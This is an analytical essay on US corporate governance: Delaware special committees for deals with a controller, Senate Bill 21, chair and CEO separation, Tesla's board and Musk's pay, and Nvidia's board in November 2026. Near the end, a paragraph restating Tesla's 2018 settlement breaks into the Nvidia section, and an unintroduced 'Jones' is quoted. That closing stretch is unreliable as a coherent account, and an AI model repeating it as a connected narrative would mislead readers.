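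A director who knows that insurers will pay has less reason to read the documents or to risk a quarrel with the chief executive. Courts could in principle require directors to make modest payments from their own money, enough to hurt but not ruin them, as Enron's directors did. But that would mean limiting insurance, and insurers and legislators have tended to restore protection when gaps appear.

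The main penalty for outside directors is therefore damage to their reputation. *Corporate Misconduct Can Cost Outside Directors Seats on Other Boards*, a PR Newswire release about research on sued companies, reports that their outside directors held an average of 0.95 seats on other companies' boards in the year before the lawsuit and 0.47 three years after it. Of those with one other seat, 96.3% lost it. Losing a seat is a heavy penalty because board seats bring pay, contacts and standing. But some directors would have retired or left those boards anyway, so the lawsuits may not account for the whole fall.

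Other evidence is mixed. *Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* (2013) lists several studies in which directors lost seats after events that hurt shareholders, such as dividend cuts and backdated share options. But the research on backdating that Da Lin cites found no such penalty. Settling before trial can also protect directors' reputations, because the public never hears them explain what they knew.

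Directors' concern for their reputations is least likely to help public shareholders when a controller chooses the directors. In the research on sued companies, outside directors left the sued company's board no more often than outside directors in general left theirs. A director who fails to supervise a controller may therefore lose seats on other boards but keep the seat the controller fills.

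## Delaware's special committees for deals with a controlling shareholder

Outside directors rarely pay damages, so Delaware has tried to protect public shareholders by giving controllers a reason to bargain fairly. If a controller lets a special committee of directors with no stake in a deal negotiate its terms, a court is more likely to leave the deal alone when shareholders sue.

### What a committee must be able to do

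A special committee needs its own advisers, because the company's managers often answer to the controller and may produce forecasts that favour the deal. It also needs authority to negotiate, not just to accept or reject the controller's terms. Its refusal must be final, so that the controller can't take a rejected deal to the full board or straight to the shareholders.

The committee that became Delaware's model negotiated Ronald Perelman's buyout of M&F Worldwide in 2011. It hired its own lawyers and bankers and had the power to "say no definitively", in the words of the Delaware Court of Chancery (2013).

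### From Weinberger to Match

When a controller is on both sides of a deal, Delaware judges normally replace the business judgment rule with a stricter standard called entire fairness. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court said this standard requires a fair process and a fair price. Whether the process is fair depends on who started the deal and chose its timing, how the two sides negotiated, and how directors and shareholders came to approve it. The price must be fair given the company's assets, earnings, prospects and market value. The court recommended using a committee of independent directors. *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (Restrepo, 2018) reports that such committees became the norm in freezeouts, in which a controller buys out the public shareholders.

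In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the controlling shareholder, Alcatel, threatened to make a lower offer directly to the shareholders if the committee refused its final price. The committee gave in. The Supreme Court ruled that approval by a committee, or by a majority-of-the-minority vote, could shift the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued, but only if the committee had real bargaining power. The judge would still decide whether the deal was fair, so the shift mattered only when the evidence was evenly balanced. Justice Holland (2012), in *Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault*, called the effect of the shift "modest".

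Controllers got this benefit from either safeguard, so they had little reason to offer both. Leo Strine, then the Court of Chancery's chief judge, compared controllers to a teenager who can go to the cinema after finishing either maths or English homework. *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) found that only a third of freezeouts structured as mergers before June 2005 required a vote by minority shareholders.

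Strine's ruling on M&F Worldwide, which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld in 2014, gave controllers a reason to offer both a special committee and a minority vote. Under the MFW rule, courts reviewed a freezeout by the lenient business judgment rule instead of entire fairness if the controller had made the deal conditional from the start on both protections.

In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court applied MFW to every deal that gives a controller a benefit other shareholders do not share, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Delaware Senate Bill 21 Controller Transactions* (2025). The case concerned the separation of the dating-app company Match Group from its parent, IAC. The court also required every committee member to be independent, so a controller could lose the protection of the business judgment rule if a single member's independence was in doubt.

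### Southern Peru

Southern Peru Copper was a thriving, nearly debt-free company listed in New York. Its controlling shareholder, Grupo México, had 63% of the votes and ties to seven of the thirteen directors. In February 2004 Grupo México proposed to sell Southern Peru its 99.15% stake in Minera México, a private mining company short of cash, for $3.05 billion in new Southern Peru shares.

Southern Peru's board formed a committee of four directors to "evaluate" the proposal. The board did not expressly authorise them to negotiate or to look for other deals, although they did negotiate. They hired Goldman Sachs, a prominent law firm and a mining consultant. In June Goldman told them that Southern Peru would be giving shares worth $3.1 billion for a company worth no more than $1.7 billion.

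The committee responded by valuing its own company's shares below their market price. Twelve days later, Goldman estimated from cash-flow forecasts that Southern Peru was worth only $2.06 billion, although the stock market valued it at $3.19 billion. One committee member later testified that this had "somewhat comforted" them. On those figures, Minera was worth about 83% as much as Southern Peru, so it might seem fair to pay 83% of Southern Peru's market value in shares, or about $2.6 billion. This comparison could justify paying about $900 million more, although nothing about Minera had changed.

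Grupo México argued that the two companies had to be valued by the same method because the market overvalued Southern Peru. But everyone agreed that Southern Peru could sell its shares for cash at the market price. Strine (2011) wrote in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* that the committee had been holding gold and traded it as if it were silver. If the directors thought the shares were overpriced, they could have asked Grupo México to buy Southern Peru instead.

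| Date in 2004 | Proposal | Shares | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grupo México's opening proposal | 72.3 million | $3.05 billion |
| July | Committee's counteroffer | 52 million | $2.1 billion |
| July or August | Grupo México's reply | More than 80 million | About $3.1 billion |
| August | Grupo México's new proposal | 67 million | $2.76 billion |
| September | Committee's new offer | 64 million | $2.95 billion |
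| October | Final agreement | 67.2 million | $3.1 billion |

The committee negotiated a reduction in the number of shares, but the share price rose during the talks, so Grupo México still got the value it had first asked for. The committee also requested a vote by minority shareholders and a right to walk away if the share price moved by more than 20%, then gave up both.

One committee member, Harold Handelsman, worked for the family that owned Cerro, which held 14% of Southern Peru. Cerro wanted to sell its stake and needed Grupo México's cooperation to do so quickly. Strine did not find that Handelsman had acted in bad faith, but concluded that Cerro's wish to sell had made him a less effective negotiator. In China, by contrast, directors backed by a large minority shareholder dissented more than other directors.

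By the time shareholders voted in March 2005, Southern Peru's 2004 profits had beaten the forecast by 37%, while Minera's had fallen slightly short. The committee did not ask Goldman for a new opinion. The deal fixed the number of shares Grupo México would receive, and those shares were worth $3.75 billion when it closed.

Strine valued Minera at $2.4 billion and awarded the difference of $1.347 billion, or $2.03 billion with interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 2012, along with more than $304 million in lawyers' fees. Grupo México's subsidiary and the directors tied to it were liable. The Court of Chancery had dismissed the committee members before trial because Southern Peru's exculpation clause protected them and the plaintiff had no evidence of disloyalty.

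The plaintiff had not challenged the committee's independence. Strine thought its members were competent and possibly well-intentioned, but had fallen into a "controlled mindset". The evidence was incomplete because the court lacked many of the committee's minutes and the lawsuit had moved slowly, so Strine calculated the damages conservatively.

### Committees that won better terms

The committee at Genentech, a biotechnology company, was much tougher. In July 2008 the Swiss drug company Roche, which owned about 56% of Genentech, offered $89 a share for the rest, and the committee refused. Early in 2009 Roche did what Alcatel had threatened to do and made a lower offer, $86.50, directly to the shareholders. The committee advised them not to sell, and in March it agreed to $95, although stock markets had fallen sharply since the first offer. The committee's refusal mattered because Roche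 needed the holders of most of the public shares to accept.

At M&F Worldwide, the special committee persuaded the controlling shareholder, Ronald Perelman, to raise his offer from $24 to $25 a share, and holders of about 65% of the public shares approved the deal. The 4% increase may not reflect hard bargaining, because a controller who expects to negotiate can start low, and the committee's chair, Paul Meister, later went to work for Perelman.

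### What studies of buyouts found

Researchers can hardly compare freezeouts with and without special committees, because almost all have one. In Restrepo and Subramanian's sample of 145 freezeouts, the only ones without a committee were at companies that had no independent directors to appoint.

After a 2001 ruling, Delaware judges applied entire fairness, a strict standard of review, to freezeouts by merger but usually not to freezeouts by tender offer, in which the controller offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. This difference allows a comparison between committees backed by strict court review and committees without it. *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (Subramanian 2007) found that public shareholders gained significantly less in tender offers than in mergers.

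Between June 2001 and June 2005, the price was on average 46% above the share price 30 trading days before the announcement in the 55 mergers, and 19% above it in the 24 tender offers. The final offer exceeded the first by 20% in mergers and 9% in tender offers. More than 90% of both kinds of deal had committees, so committees seem to win more when the controller expects a judge to examine the result. However, controllers chose the kind of deal, and tender offers involved larger companies on average.

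In June 2005 Strine proposed reviewing both kinds of deal in the same way, and the gap then closed. The table shows the average abnormal return to public shareholders from 30 trading days before the announcement to one day after it.

| Period | Mergers | Tender offers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 to June 2005 | 41.4% | 18.3% |
| After June 2005 | 19.9% | 21.7% |

Restrepo and Subramanian see this as evidence that the law affects prices. But the gap closed mainly because returns in mergers fell by half, while those in tender offers rose only slightly. The later period also included the financial crisis, so the figures do not show that Strine's proposal made public shareholders better off.

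Minority votes do not seem to have raised prices in freezeouts. Restrepo found that they became the norm in freezeouts by merger after the MFW ruling gave controllers a legal benefit for offering them, yet public shareholders gained no more than before, and deals failed no more often. One explanation is that court review had already protected shareholders about as well as a vote does. Restrepo calls the result preliminary, because freezeouts are rare and controllers decide whether to offer a vote.

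Minority shareholder votes also became less common when their legal benefit was in doubt. *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2026) found that the share of freezeouts with a minority vote fell from about 80% to 45% after three rulings in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally discouraged them.

An earlier study, *Shareholder wealth effects and bid negotiation in freeze-out deals* (2006), had more optimistic results. It found that public shareholders received more than their proportional share of the gains from freezeouts and that their negotiators had significant bargaining power. But those deals predate MFW, so a committee's approval could not yet exempt a merger from entire fairness review.

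### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 on 25 March 2025, 36 days after its introduction. Lawmakers feared that companies would leave the state after rulings such as the one against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. Taxes and fees from corporate filings supply nearly a third of Delaware's revenue (Spotlight Delaware, 2025). Foley's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law* describes how the legislature bypassed its usual process for amending company law.

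The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) made it much easier for controllers to protect a deal from lawsuits:

| | MFW and Match | Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Most deals with a controller | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |
| Taking the company private | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Committee | Every member independent in fact | At least two members, all disinterested in the board's judgement |
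| Condition of a minority vote | In place before bargaining starts | In place by the time shareholders vote |
| Votes needed | Majority of public shares | Majority of public votes cast |

The committee must have authority to negotiate and reject the deal, and must act in good faith and without gross negligence. A controller who uses neither safeguard can still try to prove that the deal was fair.

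The changes in the last two rows of the table weaken the minority vote. A controller can now hold the vote back and offer it during negotiations in return for a better price. If the public owns 40 million shares but votes only 24 million of them, the holders of just over 12 million, or 30% of the public's shares, can approve the deal.

The act also narrows the definition of a controller to someone who meets at least one of these tests:

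- holds a majority of the votes for directors;
- has the right to choose a majority of the board;
- has power equivalent to a majority holder's, through at least a third of the votes and managerial authority over the business.

A founder who runs a company with 30% of the votes and no right to choose most directors is therefore not a controller, however much the directors defer to the founder. The board's disinterested directors can approve that founder's deals without a special committee, unless most of the board is conflicted. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) considers the new boundary between influence and control one of the act's most important and neglected changes. Some law professors argue that the Match rules still apply to people earlier cases would have called controllers, a claim that *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping".

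The act also created a presumption that a listed company's directors are disinterested if they pass the stock exchange's tests of independence. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome it, and the act makes such facts harder to find. Before suing, shareholders can generally inspect only formal records, such as minutes, board papers and questionnaires about directors' independence. They usually can't get emails that might reveal a close friendship or private pressure.

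Southern Peru's purchase of Minera did not take Southern Peru private, so today a committee's approval could be enough to protect the deal. The committee lacked express authority to negotiate or reject the deal, but a board could grant that authority with one sentence in its resolution. The plaintiff would then have to show that the committee was not disinterested, did not know the material facts, or acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. Strine found no bad faith, and a court might decide that a committee that met for months with reputable advisers was not grossly negligent. The $2 billion judgment might therefore be impossible under the new law.

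### Rutledge v. Clearway

The first major challenge to the act concerned a purchase made without shareholder approval. In April 2024 Clearway Energy bought an asset linked to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million. A committee whose members met the New York Stock Exchange's test of independence approved the purchase (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued in 2025, claiming that Clearway had overpaid.

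The act applied to past deals unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025, so it covered this one. Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's power to hear fairness claims and had taken away an existing claim.

On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain that the Court of Chancery can still hear such cases, but if a deal meets the act's conditions, it cannot award damages or block the deal. The Supreme Court also ruled that Rutledge had no vested right to have the old law continue. It did not decide whether the price was fair or whether Clearway's committee met the act's conditions.

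### For and against the 2025 law

Supporters argue that the old rules were unpredictable and made ordinary business with a controller too risky. After Match, a company that wanted the business judgment rule for a routine contract with its parent needed a shareholder vote as well as a committee. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Corporate Law Amendments* welcomes the act's clarity and dismisses the idea that it will end shareholder lawsuits. Strict review can also discourage good deals. In a 2010 buyout case, a Delaware judge wrote that tougher procedures tend to raise prices but reduce the number of deals, and that shareholders overall could do better under either tougher or looser procedures.

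Critics respond that the act relies on directors whom the controller can replace. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to the presumption of independence in an open letter to the governor, according to Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025). Both sides include lawyers with a financial interest. Simpson Thacher advises companies, and Kessler Topaz, which wrote *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections For Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations*, represented the plaintiff in Match.

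Two event studies found different investor reactions to the bill. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware companies' stocks did 1.4% worse around the bill's announcement, a loss of roughly $700 billion. The losses were concentrated at companies with large shareholders or dual-class shares.

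*Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) compared S&P 500 companies over the five weeks from the bill's introduction to its signing, and found that those incorporated in Delaware performed much like the others. But other news during that period could hide a small effect, and the paper does not look separately at companies with a controlling shareholder.

Khoo and Tallarita's result is more informative because the losses were greatest where the law should matter most. Other news that day may have hurt companies with dual-class shares more, however, so the result is not conclusive. The older buyout studies also give some reason to worry, because committees won less for shareholders when strict court review did not apply. Buyouts still need both safeguards under the act, so the risk is greater in other deals, such as asset purchases from the controller.

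### Decisions no committee reviews

These safeguards apply only to deals between a company and its controller, or deals that give the controller a benefit other shareholders do not get. A controlling founder can risk the company on an unproven technology, release an unsafe product or refuse to replace a failing chief executive without making such a deal. Those decisions go to the ordinary board, if to any. Southern Peru's committee could have refused to buy Minera, but it had no power to remove Germán Larrea, who was chairman and chief executive of both Southern Peru and Grupo México.

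## Separate chairs, lead independent directors and the record at Tesla

As chairman, Larrea could normally also decide what Southern Peru's directors discussed and when. Investors who want to weaken a dominant chief executive often ask for an independent chair, or for a lead independent director who shares some of the chair's powers. In 2018 a settlement with the SEC required Tesla to replace Elon Musk as chair and add two independent directors, so its later record is a useful test of whether such changes work.

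### What a chair controls

Delaware law leaves the chair's powers almost entirely to each company's bylaws. The chair usually presides at meetings, sets the agenda, oversees the papers that directors receive and can call a special meeting. The chair has one vote, like every other director, and a majority of the board can normally choose a new chair.

The chair matters because directors mostly react to the items and papers they are given, as they did on the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. A chief executive who is also chair can put a failing project last on a crowded agenda or send 300 pages about it the night before the meeting, while an independent chair can put it first and ask for the papers a week earlier.

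A lead independent director has weaker powers than a separate chair. He or she runs the sessions that independent directors hold without managers, stands in when the chair is absent and passes on the directors' concerns to the chief executive. Many lead directors can also call the independent directors together, but dismissing a chief executive normally takes a meeting of the full board. If company rules require the lead director to approve the agenda, he or she can withhold approval until the chair adds an item, but a lead director whom the chair merely consults can only ask for the item to be added.

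The share of S&P 500 companies with different people as chair and chief executive rose from 45% in 2013 to 59% in 2023, according to Spencer Stuart's yearly surveys. But only 39% of all S&P 500 companies had an independent chair in 2023. At the other companies that had split the jobs, the chair was typically a former chief executive, a founder or another insider. Nearly every board without an independent chair has a lead director or someone with a similar role.

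### Studies of separation

A chief executive who also chairs the board runs the meetings where directors judge the chief executive's work. Defenders of the combined role say that the chief executive knows best which matters need the board's time, and that two leaders may quarrel or leave it unclear who is responsible.

Separating the roles of chair and chief executive seems to have little effect on company performance on average. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) combined 31 studies of board leadership and found little evidence of a systematic link. *A Meta-Analysis of Board Leadership Structure and Financial Performance* (Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy, 2001) combined 22 samples and found some advantage for separate roles that varied with context. A meta-analysis averages out chance differences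 between studies, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share. For example, if boards reward successful chief executives by also making them chair, the combined role will look better than it is.

An average near zero can also hide opposite effects. In *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion*, Krause and Semadeni (2013) studied large American companies that split the two jobs in the mid-2000s. Performance tended to improve after a split if the company had been doing badly, and to get worse if it had been doing well. They also distinguished three ways of splitting the jobs:

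- in an apprenticeship, the old chief executive stays on as chair while a successor takes over the company;
- in a departure, one person gives up both jobs and two people replace him or her;
- in a demotion, the chief executive keeps that job but loses the chair to somebody else.

Demotions had the strongest effects, both good and bad. The board of a struggling company may use a demotion to supervise a weak leader more closely, but at a successful company a demotion may only undermine a good leader. Some of the pattern could be chance, because companies often recover after an unusually bad year and slip after an unusually good one. Tesla's change in 2018 was a demotion.

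The evidence for lead directors is more favourable. Lamoreaux, Litov and Mauler (2019), in *Lead Independent Directors*, used American data from 1999 to 2015 and found that companies with a lead director were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed poorly, and that investors reacted well when a company created the role. They also found that the companies that created the role were larger and already had more independent boards and more institutional investors. Such companies might have dismissed more chief executives anyway, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that make a company more likely to have a lead director but should not affect dismissals in any other way. The result depends on that assumption, which is hard to check.

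A legal article summarised by Mondaq argues that independent chairs and lead directors should have made boards independent in practice, but that recent corporate scandals cast doubt on whether they have. That evidence omits any scandals these directors prevented.

### Meta's votes on an independent chair

Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed that the company appoint an independent chair. In 2017 about 51% of the votes not held by managers or directors supported the idea, according to activist investors. The figure rose to about 68% in 2019, after a series of privacy scandals.

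The 2019 proposal still failed, winning about 20% of all votes cast. Zuckerberg controlled around 58% of the votes through shares that carried ten votes each. Even if every other shareholder had voted for the proposal, it would have won no more than 42%. The board opposed it, arguing that Meta already had a lead independent director.

These votes have little direct effect, but they show directors what other investors think. The board could have acted on the 2019 result by appointing an independent chair, which did not require a shareholder vote, but Zuckerberg could then have replaced the directors who supported the change.

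### The 2018 settlement at Tesla

Musk held only about a fifth of Tesla's shares in 2018, so public shareholders could in principle outvote him. On 7 August he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The SEC sued him for fraud in September, alleging that he had not agreed even the basic terms with any investor.

The New York Times reported that Musk had threatened to resign if the board made him accept an earlier settlement, and that the directors gave way. That settlement would have removed him as chair for two years. Two days after the SEC sued, he accepted a three-year ban from the role. Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk, SEC settle fraud charges* lists the other main terms as an independent chair within 45 days, two new independent directors, and controls on Musk's communications. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million. According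 to Talking Biz News, the settlement also required a permanent committee to oversee what Musk told investors, including on Twitter.

Musk remained chief executive and a director. Bloomberg's *Tesla's SEC Deal May Finally Throttle Elon Musk's Dominance—and Conflicts* (2018) suggested that the settlement might bring reforms that governance experts thought Tesla had needed for years.

| Requirement | What Tesla did |
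|---|---|
| Independent chair | Chose Robyn Denholm, a Tesla director since 2014 |
| Two new independent directors | Appointed Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, an executive at the pharmacy company Walgreens |
| Oversight of Musk's statements | Adopted a policy in December 2018 that required approval in advance for some of them |

Ellison had described himself as a close friend of Musk two months before he joined the board, and he owned about 3 million Tesla shares. He could still pass the exchange's independence test, which does not consider friendship, and his large investment gave him a reason to care about the share price. Wilson-Thompson was the only director added under the settlement who had no obvious connection to Musk, and the board still included his brother Kimbal and several of Musk's old associates.

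In a television interview that December, Musk said it was unrealistic to expect Denholm to control him, because he was the largest shareholder and could call a shareholder vote. The three-year ban expired in 2021, but Denholm remained chair.

### Oversight of Musk's posts

In February 2019 Musk wrote that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Four hours later he corrected himself, because the company expected to deliver only about 400,000. The SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt. It then emerged that Musk had not submitted any tweets for approval since the policy began, because he thought none of them needed it.

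The judge told the two sides to negotiate. In April 2019 they agreed to replace a vague requirement to clear important information with a list of topics, such as production figures and possible mergers. A Tesla lawyer had to approve posts on those topics in advance.

The dispute continued despite the list. In 2019 Musk posted without approval about solar roof production, and in May 2020 he wrote that Tesla's share price was too high. Tesla's lawyers decided that neither post needed approval. The SEC disagreed and, in a letter that became public in 2021, accused Tesla of neglecting its duties under the court's order. The SEC did not take the company back to court over the two posts. Musk later asked the courts to end the arrangement, but they refused.

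The oversight may have stopped some posts without anyone outside Tesla knowing. In the disputes that became public, however, the SEC objected and Tesla defended Musk. Tesla's directors could discipline or dismiss him, a power no tweet policy could replace, but there is no public sign that they threatened to use it.

### What Tesla paid its directors

Tesla paid its directors mainly in share options, which became extremely valuable as the share price rose. A Detroit pension fund sued in 2020, claiming that the directors had overpaid themselves since 2017. In 2023 the directors agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to return cash and options worth about $735 million and to give up their pay for 2021 to 2023.

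Denholm made about $280 million by selling shares from her options in 2021 and 2022, and later described the money as life-changing. Options can align a director's interests with those of shareholders, since they are worth nothing unless the share price rises. They also make a board seat expensive to lose. A director who believes Musk's departure would halve the share price has another reason to keep him happy, even without a personal tie to him.

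The returned pay reduced the directors' past gains, but it came from a shareholder's lawsuit, not from an objection by an independent director.

### The court's findings on Musk's 2018 pay

Tesla's board had approved a pay award for Musk in January 2018, eight months before the settlement. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, explain that the award gave him options in 12 instalments, each for 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn an instalment, Musk had to meet one target for Tesla's market value and another for its revenue or profit. The market value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion, and Tesla was worth less than $60 billion at the time of the award. By early 2023, he had met enough targets to earn every instalment.

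Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued over the award. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Musk was a controlling shareholder for the purposes of the award and had not shown that it was fair (Morris James, 2026). The court cancelled the options, which could have been worth about $56 billion. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but the court applied the entire fairness standard because he also had great influence over managers and directors. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who decided the case, used the term "superstar CEO" for the kind of power that Hamdani and Kastiel describe.

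Four directors on the pay committee had negotiated for Tesla, and the court examined their ties to Musk:

| Committee member | Main ties |
|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis, committee chair | Long friendship with Musk; investments in several of Musk's companies |
| Antonio Gracias | Friend of about 20 years; shared family holidays; large gains from investing in Musk's companies |
| Brad Buss | Former finance chief of SolarCity, which Musk chaired; owed much of his wealth to SolarCity and Tesla |
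| Robyn Denholm | Owed most of her wealth to her pay as a Tesla director |

Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, who often acted as the go-between, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

The way the award was negotiated mattered more than any one friendship. Musk proposed the basic terms, and the committee never made a serious counteroffer. It did not compare the award with what other companies paid, though the award was 33 times larger than the nearest comparable one, Musk's own previous award. Musk set much of the timetable and at one point reduced his own request, and he testified that he had in effect been negotiating against himself.

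The directors argued that Tesla needed the award to keep Musk and motivate him. The court replied that his 21.9% stake already gave him a strong incentive, since he stood to gain almost $11 billion from every $50 billion increase in Tesla's value. The board also cited his work at other companies as a reason for the award, but the award did not require him to spend any fixed amount of time at Tesla.

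The committee obtained one term that seemed to restrict Musk, which required him to hold his shares for five years after exercising the options. But the court found that the directors adopted it partly because it lowered the cost Tesla had to report in its accounts.

### The purchase of SolarCity

Two years earlier, another Delaware judge had viewed the same board's work more favorably. Shareholders had sued over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar-panel company, for about $2.6 billion in shares. Musk was the largest shareholder of both companies, and Tesla did not form a special committee. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2022 that Musk had been too involved in the process but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023.

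The directors had done more than ratify Musk's plan. They declined to pursue the purchase of SolarCity when he proposed it in early 2016 and returned to it only that summer. Tesla first offered at least 0.122 of a Tesla share for each SolarCity share. Its bankers then found that SolarCity was running short of cash, and the final price was 0.110, about 10% lower. The judge gave Denholm credit for helping to lead the review and had no doubt about her independence.

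Directors' ties do not easily explain why the two judgments differ, because Denholm and most of her colleagues had much the same ties in both cases. One likely explanation is that the bankers could check SolarCity's finances, but nobody could calculate what Tesla would be worth if Musk left. The directors also had more to lose by refusing his pay than by turning down SolarCity, because they could turn down SolarCity and still have Musk as chief executive.

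### What the shareholders approved

Supporters of the pay award have a strong reply to the court. In March 2018, about 73% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Musk and his brother favoured it. Tesla's value then rose more than tenfold, so those shareholders made far more than they gave up. If they were content with the bargain, it is not clear who a judge would protect by cancelling the award.

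The court found that the shareholders had not known enough when they voted. Tesla had described the committee members as independent and had not disclosed that Musk and Ehrenpreis discussed the terms before the committee began its work. The vote therefore did not shift the burden of proof from Musk to the plaintiff.

Tesla held another vote in June 2024 and sent shareholders the full judgment beforehand. About 72% of the votes again supported the award, not counting the two brothers' shares. This makes it hard to argue that investors had simply been misled about the directors' friendships. But shareholders faced a different question in 2024, because Musk had already done the work. They might vote yes to keep him at Tesla, or because they felt the company should honour its promise, while still thinking that tougher directors would have agreed to less in 2018. McCormick refused to let the second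 vote reverse her decision.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the justices chose the narrowest of three ways to decide the appeal. They held that cancelling the options was the wrong remedy because it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, report that the plaintiff received $1 in damages.

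The reversal left open whether Musk and the directors were liable. The justices had "varying views" on that question, according to Morris James, and WSGR's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* (2025) likewise notes that the opinion did not address the trial court's rulings on liability. The findings about the committee therefore remain one judge's assessment after a full trial, which no higher court has endorsed or rejected.

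A similar lawsuit would face greater obstacles today. Under Delaware's 2025 law, a shareholder without a majority generally needs at least one-third of the votes to count as a controller, and Musk's 21.9% falls below that. Tesla has also moved to Texas, where it adopted a rule that shareholders must hold at least 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX later chose the same minimum.

### The 2025 awards

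After the lower court cancelled Musk's 2018 options, Tesla's board formed a special committee of two directors, Denholm and Wilson-Thompson, to negotiate his pay. Both held positions connected with the 2018 settlement, and neither was an old friend of Musk, so the committee was the clearest test of what the settlement had changed.

In August 2025 the committee approved an interim award of 96 million shares, worth about $29 billion. Tesla would cancel this award if the courts restored Musk's 2018 options, so that he could not collect both. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options in December, and O'Kane (2025), in *Elon Musk's $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*, expected Tesla to revoke the interim award.

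In September the board proposed a much larger award, which shareholders approved in November.

| | 2018 award | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators for Tesla | Ehrenpreis, Gracias, Buss and Denholm | Denholm and Wilson-Thompson |
| Maximum size | About 12% of the shares | About 12% of the shares |
| Lowest market-value target | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| Highest market-value target | $650 billion | $8.5 trillion |
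| Shareholder support | About 73%, excluding Musk and his brother | More than 75%, including Musk |

If Musk meets every target, the new shares will be worth about $1 trillion. The committee was much more thorough than in 2018. It met dozens of times over several months, had its own advisers and published a long account of the talks. Musk must wait at least seven and a half years before he owns any of the shares outright, and the last two instalments require a plan for his succession. Tesla's value would have to rise about eightfold for him to earn the full award, compared with about elevenfold for the 2018 award.

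A more independent committee held more meetings and won some useful conditions, but it offered Musk the same fraction of the company. Musk had said in early 2024 that he wanted about 25% of the votes before he would be comfortable developing AI and robotics at Tesla, and that he might otherwise build such products elsewhere. During the negotiations he again raised the possibility of prioritizing other companies. Denholm then warned shareholders in a letter that Tesla could lose him if they rejected the award.

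The directors may have been right that refusing would cost shareholders more than agreeing, which is the usual dilemma with a superstar chief executive. Directors with no ties to Musk would face the same dilemma unless they had a credible successor and could risk losing him. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Tesla's directors had contacted search firms about finding a successor, but Denholm denied it.

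The vote gave the committee's judgement some support. Texas law allowed Musk to vote his own shares, about 15% of the total. If three-quarters of all shares were voted, his made up a fifth of the votes cast, and just under 70% of the other votes supported the award. That is a clear majority and close to the results in 2018 and 2024.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia is a clearer example of a superstar chief executive, because Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of the company's shares. No shareholder could stop the board from dismissing him.

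| Date | What the board did |
|---|---|
| 8 November | Opened an investigation under a committee of independent directors and expressed confidence in Huang |
| 10 November | Independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell to investigate |
| 11 November | Accepted Huang's resignation |
| 17 November | Formed a committee on national security and export controls, and rejected Huang's offer to return |
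| 22 November | Voted to reinstate Huang as chief executive and director |

Tesla separated the roles of chair and chief executive in 2018 under a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission over Elon Musk's tweets about taking the company private. The settlement required Musk to give up the chair for at least three years, and required Tesla to appoint an independent chair and two new independent directors. Robyn Denholm, a director since 2014, became chair that November, while Musk remained chief executive. Because a regulator required the change, it is weak evidence that Tesla's independent directors were willing to constrain Musk themselves.

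The events of 17 November are better evidence of constraint. Huang wrote that morning that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. By evening Jones had told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The company reported record revenue the same day, so the directors turned down a successful founder who openly wanted his job back.

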